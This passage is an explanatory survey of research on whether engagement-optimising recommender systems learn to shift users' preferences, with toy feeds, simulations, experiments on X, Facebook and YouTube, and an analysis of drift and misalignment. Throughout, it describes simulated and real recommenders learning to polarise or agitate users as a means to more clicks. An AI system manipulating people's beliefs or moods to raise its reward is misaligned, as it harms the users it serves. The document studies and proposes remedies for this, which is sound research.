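Polarising this user could bring more clicks. Thirty left-wing posts at the original rate would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the ceiling, the total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3. The program learned a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts until about halfway, and mostly left-wing posts after that. For right-wing users,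 it used the same strategy with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist user, whom no post could polarise, posts that matched the user's original tastes. The program treated politically similar users the same way, even if they had not appeared in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender has an instrumental goal of affecting the user's opinions. They say a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Researchers can simulate that world but cannot create it for real users. The program shows long runs of posts that a user seldom clicks, which is strong evidence of exploitation because those runs would make little sense if they did not change the user.

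A much simpler recommender earned similar totals. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the program kept converging on polarisation when a safer policy would have earned nearly as much. However, the comparison is slightly flawed because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the simple recommender also polarises its users a little by accident.

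The strategy depends heavily on the assumptions about users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarisation rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. In their model, no post moderates anyone's views, and nobody closes the app during a run of disagreeable posts. If the model included either possibility, the middle part of the strategy might not be worthwhile.

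### Measuring and penalising shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how far a recommender shifts users' preferences. They represented each simulated user's preference as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees. Their choices became more predictable around 80 degrees and especially around 270, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting their preferences there. Users also drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

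Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at that moment, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They then trained other recommenders to maximise the sum of all three scores, which penalises changing users' preferences so that they choose items that score poorly by the last two measures.

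| Items judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, but it led people to choose items that would have been worth nothing to them under their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty prevented the most extreme shifts but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 per cent.

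A company cannot observe its users' preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model of users on 7,500 simulated histories of what people saw and chose, and used it to train and score recommenders. The penalised recommender still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the user model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, so a company relying on such estimates could underestimate the harm.

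Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that this may not happen in real settings. The scoring also involves a judgement, because a random feed is only a rough stand-in for how people would change on their own, and a penalty for moving away from the original preferences counts against a recommender that introduces someone to a new hobby.

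### Removing the credit for changing people

Penalising a recommender for moving people away from a chosen baseline gives it a reason to keep them near that baseline. Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the incentive to influence people in either direction. Their path-specific objective credits an action only for effects that reach the reward without passing through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. A part of the world is delicate if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what would be good for it.

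In practice, the designers calculate the reward as if the delicate part had taken some default value. They can freeze it at its current value, estimate how it would change without interference, or simulate it under a policy they trust. For the toy feed, freezing the user's mood gives these two-day totals:

| User today | Calm item today | Provocative item today |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
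| Agitated | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |

The feed therefore shows calm items to settled users and provocative ones to agitated users, just as version A does. It gains nothing by agitating anyone, but it still takes advantage of people who are already agitated. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The agent won't push the person into the river, but if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

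Unlike a myopic score, this method lets designers choose which delayed effects to reward. When Farquhar and colleagues applied it to the simulated feed from Krueger and colleagues, they stopped rewarding the system for changing users' interests but still rewarded it for earning their loyalty. Users' interests drifted less, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

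Some drift remained, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a feed that chose at random changed them. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are also harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues consider hard to prove. Designers would also need a correct causal diagram, some way to observe states such as beliefs, and a decision about which states are delicate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that the method requires, so designers must rely on simulation or further assumptions.

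Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to reward a feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the original user. This is a special case in which the user's preferences are frozen. Kenton and colleagues worried that such a model can absorb the effects of past recommendations. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if offered individually. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a different problem. If someone develops an interest in politics independently of the feed, a feed rewarded according to a frozen model will keep recommending too little of it.

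### Recommenders in use

A company's recommender can learn to change its users only if its choices affect them, changing them raises the measured reward, and training or selection covers a long enough period to capture that gain. Using reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the period is long enough. For example, Krueger and colleagues' myopic players were reinforcement learners that gave no weight to future rewards.

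Facebook has described a system that meets at least the third condition. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) report in *Horizon* that the company used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications. The earlier system combined predicted reactions in a weighted sum, much as X's feed does. The new one estimated the long-run value of sending and of not sending each notification, with rewards for activity on Facebook and a penalty for every notification sent. It retrained daily on data from people for whom it had made these decisions. In an A/B test, it performed about as well as the old system at first and then better.

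Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to training the system on its own data, because a system trained on another policy's data misjudges actions that are rare in that data. People forming a habit of opening the app could produce a similar improvement, and the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Their software also checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It looks for a recorded feature of the situation that the system's actions change and that predicts the reward. The feature need not concern a person's mind. This test is close to Everitt and colleagues' path condition, though engineers use it to find opportunities rather than dangers.

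YouTube has tried reinforcement learning in at least two forms. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one published system learned a policy for choosing from around a million videos, and its main metric was the time people spent watching. It did not run the whole recommender. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the other, which replaced one part of the homepage's ranking score. The paper calls the old score myopic. The new score used an estimate of engagement over a longer period instead of the engagement expected from the video itself. In a three-week live test on a small fraction of users, sessions had more engagement time than under the old score.

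Longer sessions could mean that the recommender had changed people's tastes or that it had served their existing tastes better. The test did not measure preferences, so it offers little support for the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that real platforms make their users more predictable. Ie and colleagues' simulations even give some evidence against it. Their far-sighted recommenders chose higher-quality items than the myopic ones, because good items kept the simulated users in longer sessions. Carroll and colleagues' far-sighted recommender served its users worse because engagement in that simulation depended on the preferences they ended up with. In both cases, the effect of planning ahead followed from the researchers' assumptions about people.

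Several newer systems aim at long-term results without fully planning ahead. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a language model. Its training gives more weight to kinds of engagement that separate models, trained on historical data, associate with long-term satisfaction. The engineers chose this over full reinforcement learning because it was simpler and more stable and used fewer resources. It could still introduce an incentive to change users. If a certain kind of viewing changes people's habits so that they return more often, it will be correlated with good outcomes in the historical data, and the ranker will favour it without estimating any effect on the viewer.

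Generative recommenders, which produce candidate items instead of only scoring them, can also learn from rewards. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports experiments on data from Kuaishou's live-streaming platform. Reinforcement learning and a reward applied during generation both shifted the candidates towards business objectives. Whether such a system has an incentive to change its users depends on whether those objectives include users' later behaviour. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Makeev and colleagues (2026) extend session-level reinforcement learning to retrieval, so delayed effects can influence which items reach the ranker.

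Pinterest openly rewards its recommenders for one kind of change in users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for deeper sessions and for people taking up uses of the site beyond their established interests. These rewards improved engagement and retention metrics in A/B tests, and Pinterest now uses them in several parts of its service. The designers deliberately included this change in the objective, so a recommender is rewarded for leading someone who came for recipes to start planning a garden.

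## Side effect, means or aim: experiments on live platforms

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to change people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it is easier to find posts that a predictable user will click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

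A feed could get more clicks from users who are more predictable, as an invented example shows. One user clicks half of all political posts, whichever side they come from. Another clicks 90 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Both click half of the posts in an even random mixture, but a feed that can choose what to show gets 0.5 clicks per post from the first user and, by showing only left-wing posts, 0.9 from the second. The feed would therefore get more clicks if it made the first user behave like the second.

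In an endnote, Russell says a simple program that learns to predict clicks from past examples may not change people's preferences unless staff use A/B tests to choose between versions. He says reinforcement learning will change them if the program keeps track of the user's state or history, and so will bandit algorithms, which learn by trial which option brings the highest immediate reward. His claim about A/B tests agrees with the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, in which selection between myopic learners produced far-sighted behaviour. His claim about bandits goes further than those experiments support, since learners that counted only immediate rewards mostly ignored the incentive when nothing selected between them.

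Russell repeats the claim in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. His reference is a magazine article he co-wrote.

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) asked whether anyone had data, accepting that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubting that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, so the gain might be tiny compared with that from showing them what they already want. A feed can also change what people click by giving them information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch it for years without any change in preferences.

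The commenter reallyeli suggested a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political posts, so the feed shows them more, which makes them more extreme. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a Facebook research paper, describes a similar loop, in which a system keeps showing a user objectionable videos and receives positive feedback, and the user may start to actively seek them out. In this explanation, the feed changes people, but it would show them the same things even if they didn't change.

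zdgroff proposed testing Russell's claim by giving some people a recommender and checking whether they became more predictable than others. In reply, reallyeli said that this would prove nothing about the algorithm's "intentions", and suggested offering the algorithm a choice between an item that people were likely to click and one that fewer would click but that would polarise those who did. In a later exchange with another commenter, reallyeli asked what would happen if extreme posts did not make people more predictable. Would training still select a model that showed them?

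### Three readings and two tests

An effect on users can stand in three relations to the system that causes it:

- It is a *side effect* if the system's policy would be the same without it.
- It is a *means* if the policy depends on the effect because the effect raises some other quantity, such as clicks.
- It is an *aim* if the policy depends on the effect whether or not it raises anything else.

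Russell claims that changed preferences are a means to clicks, while reallyeli explains them as a side effect. They would be an aim if, for example, a platform's owner had the feed built to change public opinion and accepted fewer clicks as a result.

Two changes in how users react would distinguish between a side effect, a means and an aim. In the first, items stop altering the user's state. After retraining, a system that had used the effect as a means would change its policy, while one that had produced it as a side effect would not. Kasirzadeh and Evans make the same comparison in their definition of exploiting user tampering. In the second, items still alter the user's state, but the altered state no longer raises clicks. A system that used the effect only as a means would stop producing it, while one that aimed at it would continue.

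In the toy feed, the state is the user's mood. To stop items from altering it, let each user's mood vary for reasons unrelated to the feed. To stop agitation from raising clicks, lower an agitated user's chance of clicking a provocative item from 0.8 to 0.5. The feed can then get 0.5 clicks a day from a user in either mood, so agitating a settled user costs 0.1 clicks on the first day and earns nothing afterwards. Three feeds that can learn about these changes respond as follows:

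| What the feed pursues | Policy now | If items stop altering mood | If agitation stops raising clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's clicks | Calm items for settled users, provocative ones for agitated users | No change | No change |
| Clicks over ten days | Provocative items for everyone | Settled users get calm items | Settled users get calm items |
| Agitated users | Provocative items for everyone | No preference between items | Provocative items for everyone |

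Agitation is a side effect of the feed that optimises for today's clicks, a means for the feed that optimises for clicks over ten days, and the aim of the third feed.

Version B's fixed rule would not respond to either change, but the staff who adopted it might, because B would lose a repeat of their two-week test in both cases. Agitation is therefore a means for the operation as a whole. But if agitation merely stopped raising clicks, B would lose by only 6.9 clicks to 7, and staff might not notice such a small gap.

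reallyeli guessed that training would select the same model even if extreme posts had no effect on people, because such posts get clicks straight away. The toy feed fits this guess if a settled user's chance of clicking a provocative item rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Provocative items then beat calm ones in both moods on the very first day. A feed that pursues ten-day clicks shows them to everyone, and would go on doing so if they stopped altering anyone's mood. It collects extra clicks because its users are agitated, but its policy doesn't depend on that, so the agitation is a side effect. Showing that a far-sighted feed profits from changing people would therefore not be enough to prove Russell right.

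Both tests change how users react and then observe the ranker, whereas experiments on live platforms change what people see and then observe the effect on them.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active users in the United States to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for seven weeks that summer. X took no part in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

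About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments. Among some 1,200 chronological users, about half switched the algorithm on. Among some 3,800 algorithmic users, about half switched it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed where they were:

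| | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The differences from switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, but none of those from switching it off is. When people switched it on, a combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and an index of all their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. That shift would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how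 warmly they felt towards each party.

Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm tended to show posts that were already popular, with an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Liberal posts made up 33 per cent of the algorithmic feed, only one point more than in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3 per cent against 21.5) and fewer from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7).

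Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and a chronological feed would still show them posts from those accounts after they switched it off. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds that these people would have seen contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological feed. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had presumably followed such accounts before the study began, and they kept following them when they switched to the chronological feed.

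This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and later off. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the study. Chronological users were older and better educated, and had deliberately changed the default setting. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics left the results much the same, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute. The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are also imprecise. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

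### Why X's feed favoured conservative posts

The experiment is good evidence that X's feed changed some people's opinions, but it doesn't show whether the change was a side effect, a means or an aim. It could be a side effect if activists' posts simply drew more reactions. The weights Twitter had published a few months earlier were for short-term reactions such as likes and replies, so changing readers' beliefs did not itself raise a post's score.

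It could still have been a means for the wider operation. If people who follow activists come back more often, long A/B tests would have favoured versions of the ranker that led people to follow activists. Engagement and conservative opinions both rose in the experiment, but the algorithmic feed could have raised each separately.

Some people suspect that the skew was an aim, because Elon Musk had bought the company the previous year and later endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk owned it. The skew could therefore have arisen without Musk wanting it, although his wishes could have added to it.

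Researchers can check whether engagement accounts for a skew. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes an audit that used bots to record TikTok's recommendations and found a skew towards Republican videos. The researchers then modelled what TikTok would have recommended to the bots based only on public metrics, such as a video's likes and shares and a channel's followers. A skew larger than the model predicts would count against the simplest side-effect explanation. It would not establish an aim, because a ranker relies on predictions about each viewer, which can differ from public totals.

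X has since replaced the ranker that Gauthier and colleagues studied, so the same experiment might find a different skew today, or none.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the largest studies had found no political effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

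*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For some of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the control group. The researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party, belief in false claims, and how extreme and consistent people's views were.

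Consistency is perhaps the closest of these outcomes to the predictability in Russell's claim, and it did not fall when people saw less from their own side. But both Meta experiments took something away from people who had already been using the platforms, and Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that such experiments can miss lasting effects. If a single provocative item left a toy user permanently agitated, switching that user to calm items would change nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that the feed had never had any effect.

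The Facebook and X results also conflict less than they appear to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on Facebook but could have missed a slightly smaller one, and the shift in opinion on X was about 0.12. The outcomes differed too, since the opinions that shifted on X were about current events, while hostility between parties did not change on either platform.

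The experiments provide even less evidence about why Facebook's algorithm ranked posts as it did. People spent less time on a chronological feed, which shows that the algorithm was good at holding their attention, but it could have done so either by serving their existing tastes or by changing them. One result slightly supports the first explanation. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced the supply of like-minded posts, people reacted to a larger share of those they still saw. This would be expected if they already wanted such posts, but the remaining posts may also have been the most appealing ones.

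Experiments of this kind also cannot detect changes that reach everybody. If a ranking algorithm rewards divisive posts, people may write more of them, and both the treatment and control groups will see the extra posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the chronological-feed experiment leaves out this indirect influence.

### Making X's feed more or less hostile

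A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in the feed. They used a browser extension that intercepted a person's X feed and rearranged it within about three seconds, without X's help.

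A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. The changes lasted a week in summer 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study.

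The participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They also answered short surveys, placed among the posts, about their mood:

| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
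| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The change was small, at two points out of a hundred, but Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. The results show that posts can change people's feelings within days, much as provocative items do in the toy feed. They don't show that X's own ranker has this effect overall, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two actual feeds and found no change in feelings towards the parties.

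Unlike the other studies, this one also offers some evidence about whether hostility increases engagement. Anger can be a means to engagement only if angry people engage more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes, reposts or replies in either direction. Political posts got more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. The differences in anger and sadness had also disappeared by the survey after the experiment, so they might not last long enough to raise engagement much. On the face of it, hostility looks more like a side effect of showing people politics than a means to engagement.

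But the study is far too small to settle the matter. People with fewer hostile posts made 1.49 visits a day, compared with 1.53 in their control group, and the researchers could not distinguish this 2.6 per cent difference from chance. Instagram's staff consider a change of 0.066 per cent in visits meaningful, so a difference about one-fortieth as large could still decide which version of a feed a company keeps.

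### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Critics have accused YouTube of drawing viewers into "filter bubbles", where they see mostly one side, and down "rabbit holes", where videos become steadily more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested both ideas in four experiments with 8,883 people (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and recommendations collected from YouTube.

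In the filter-bubble experiments, participants began with one video and chose each later video from four recommendations. Some participants saw three recommendations from the same side as the video they had just watched, while others saw an even balance of the two sides. People could watch up to five videos, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports an average viewing time of 23 minutes. In the rabbit-hole experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

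The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. The opening video did affect the opinions of moderates, so the surveys could detect a change. Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

The recommendations in these experiments followed fixed rules and did not learn from viewers, so the experiments cannot show what YouTube's recommender optimises for, though they do bear on what it could gain. If one session hardly changes people's politics, a recommender rewarded for what happens within a single session would gain little by changing them. It could still gain reward by slanting its recommendations, because the slant affects how long people watch. Any political change that built up over the following months would then be a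 side effect.

Other researchers have used bots to test how the real recommender responds when users change what they watch. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Hosseinmardi and others, whose bots began with the viewing histories of real people, some of whom had watched extremist videos. When the bots switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too. A recommender would be expected to keep offering extreme videos if it aimed to keep people extreme, or if it used extremism as a means to longer viewing. The result therefore suggests that the recommender follows its viewers' recent choices, though it may also have learned that people who lose interest in extreme videos seldom return to them.

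Another advantage of bots is that the experimenter controls how they react. A programmer could write bots that never change their habits whatever they watch, as the test for a means requires, or bots that become more extreme without watching more. But YouTube has more than two billion users a month, so a few thousand bots would barely affect what its models learn. The company itself could train one copy of its recommender entirely on bots whose habits never change and another on bots whose habits do, then compare the two copies' recommendations.

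## Departures from what was intended, and whose intentions count

Judging whether a feed has gone wrong requires comparing what it promotes with what its designers, or other people, wanted it to promote. Knowing whether it agitates people as a side effect, a means or an aim is not enough. A system promotes a result if its policy makes that result more common than it would be under a stated alternative, such as a random ordering. Side effects count, so a feed can promote something without having it as a goal.

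### What counts as drift

A system has drifted if the gap between what it promotes and what its designers meant it to promote has grown since deployment. If G(t) is the size of that gap after t days, measured against what the designers intended at launch, then the system has drifted by day t when G(t) > G(0). Misalignment is a broader term for any mismatch between what a system promotes and what a named party wants from it, whether the mismatch was there from the start or developed later.

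Version A of the toy feed can drift even if nobody changes it. Suppose its designers want it to show items that users consider worth their time. At launch every user is settled, so it shows only calm items and the gap is zero. Then bad news outside the feed starts to agitate 2 per cent of the settled users each night. Version A shows those users provocative items, which keep them agitated. After thirty nights 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, of users are still settled, and 45 per cent of the items shown are ones that users call a waste of time. The model predicts clicks as well as it did at launch. Expected clicks have risen from 0.50 to 0.64 per user per day, so a team that watches only clicks would think the feed was improving.

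Other changes are easy to confuse with drift:

| What happens to the toy feed | Items not worth users' time, at launch | Later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A runs while bad news agitates users | 0% | 45% | Drift |
| Version B shows everyone provocative items | 100% | 100% | Wrong from the start |
| Staff launch version B for its clicks, then decide they want worthwhile items | 100% | 100% | The designers changed their minds |
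| Calm items lose their appeal and version A has not yet noticed | 0% | 0% | The model lost accuracy |

In the third case, the feed still does what its designers wanted at launch, so it has not drifted, but it is misaligned with what they want now. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 may have reflected a change in what its designers wanted, or it may have corrected a proxy that had never matched their aim.

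The last case needs more explanation because engineers often call a loss of accuracy "data drift" or "concept drift". Suppose a settled user's chance of clicking a calm item falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Until the model learns this from its logs, version A keeps showing calm items and misses some clicks, but users still find every item worth their time. Retraining restores the model's accuracy, and it now predicts that provocative items, at 0.4, will get more clicks than calm ones. The feed switches to provocative items, so the retraining that fixed the loss of accuracy has caused drift.

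Drift has several possible causes. Users may change, as in the first case. The system's own updating may cause drift, as when staff keep whichever copy of version A wins a ten-day test and so select for errors that agitate people. Creators may learn what the formula rewards and make more of it. Staff may make many small edits, each for a good reason, that together change the feed in a way nobody chose.

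### Which intention to compare against

"What the designers meant" can refer to what the company said in public, to the target it set its staff, or to what the designers would endorse if they saw the results. Suppose a company promises its users worthwhile items, tells its staff to raise two-week clicks, and adopts version B. The feed departs from the public promise on its first day but meets the internal target. Nobody knows whether the staff would endorse it until the staff learn that it works by agitating people.

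Public statements are easy to find but may be advertising, and the internal targets that guide daily work are usually proxies for something else. Endorsement, or whether designers approve of a result once they see it, comes closest to what people mean by "this isn't what we wanted", because designers often have no view about a result beforehand. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, found a common pattern in how companies repair recommenders. Staff notice a bad outcome, name it (clickbait, for example), train a model to recognise it, and adjust the ranking. They can be disappointed by clickbait without already having a policy against it.

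Endorsement is unreliable evidence because a company under investigation has a strong incentive to claim afterwards that it never wanted the results. Its managers' decisions are better evidence if they knew the results, had a remedy available and knew what the company would give up by adopting it. Facebook's internal documents record decisions of this kind.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

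In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He presented this as better for people's well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. Stray and colleagues called the new measure an explicit proxy for well-being and noted that Facebook had published nothing about its results.

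Some results became public in autumn 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used them for the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. They report that staff also discussed a less public motive, which was that users had begun to interact less with the platform. The company scored interactions with points:

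| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without added text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook's ranking had treated every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes since 2017, before the announcement.

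An invented pair of posts shows what this formula favours, leaving the multipliers aside:

| | Like | Emoji reaction | Significant comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.85 |
| Political accusation | 0.05 | 0.06, all angry | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.55 |

The photo would draw more than twice as many responses, but the accusation ranks higher. Most of the accusation's score comes from comments, and the formula gives an insulting comment as many points as a congratulatory one.

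Facebook's researchers found much the same on the real feed. In memos quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, they wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that 80 per cent of its posts were now negative, up from half. Merrill and Oremus describe a 2019 analysis in which angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

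Staff proposed several remedies. One was to stop favouring posts that the system expected to collect comments and shares as people passed them on. Facebook did this for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposals to Zuckerberg, reported that he did not think the company could apply this one broadly. She said he was open to testing it, but the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, which by then was a metric. Another remedy, in place from April 2019, demoted posts with disproportionately many angry reactions, though its effect is unclear from the documents.

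Facebook cut the weight of the anger emoji from five likes to four in 2018, cut it to one and a half in 2020 along with the other emoji, and set it to zero in September 2020. By then, staff had been circulating proposals to cut it for more than a year. Company data scientists found that after the final cut, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before.

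Cutting the weight on anger did not change the larger weights. In the invented example, the cut lowers the accusation's score from 1.55 to 1.25, which is still higher than the wedding photo's score. Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

### What kind of departure it was

Facebook's feed partly departed from its public aim from the start, because its formula gave thirty points to a significant comment whatever its tone, and so rewarded arguments. One employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. The feed also drifted as parties and publishers changed what they posted once they saw what the formula rewarded. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook engineering vice-president, told the Wall Street Journal that people will exploit any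 optimisation in some way. Separating the effect of the original formula from the later drift would take comparable measurements of divisive posts from before and after the formula change.

The feed had hardly departed from the internal target, since an angry comment counted towards it like any other. The model's predictions had not become less accurate either, since a model that gives a furious comment a high probability has predicted well when someone posts one. The 2018 announcement changed the goal itself, but the later cuts to the weight on anger look more like corrections to a proxy for that goal, because the public aim stayed the same.

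People at the company were divided over whether to endorse the results. The researchers who saw them wanted to change the formula, while Zuckerberg accepted a broad change only if it did not reduce interactions too much. His decision is informative because the remedy meant giving up some engagement, but we can't tell from it alone whether he was protecting engagement itself or well-being, for which the metric was officially a proxy. This looks like a preference for engagement over fewer false and divisive posts, but somebody who still trusted the proxy would have set the same condition.

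### Does an engaging feed serve its owner?

One could argue simply that none of this was misalignment. AI researchers often call a system aligned if it acts on the values of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. A feed's principal would be the company that owns it, pays for its computers and can switch it off, and that company's paying customers are advertisers. If engagement brings in revenue, an engaging feed does what its principal wants. On this view, users who wish they had scrolled less may have a complaint against the company, much as shoppers who wish they had bought fewer sweets may have one against the shop, but the feed is not malfunctioning.

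One reply is that the company is not the only principal. Stray and colleagues define the problem for recommenders as matching the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. Users' goals are not always the ones their behaviour suggests. Many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of their past month and asking how well it fits their goals. Such judgements are better informed than a click, but they can undervalue what the person wanted at the time. Someone may regret an evening of silly videos and still choose the same again after the next hard day at work.

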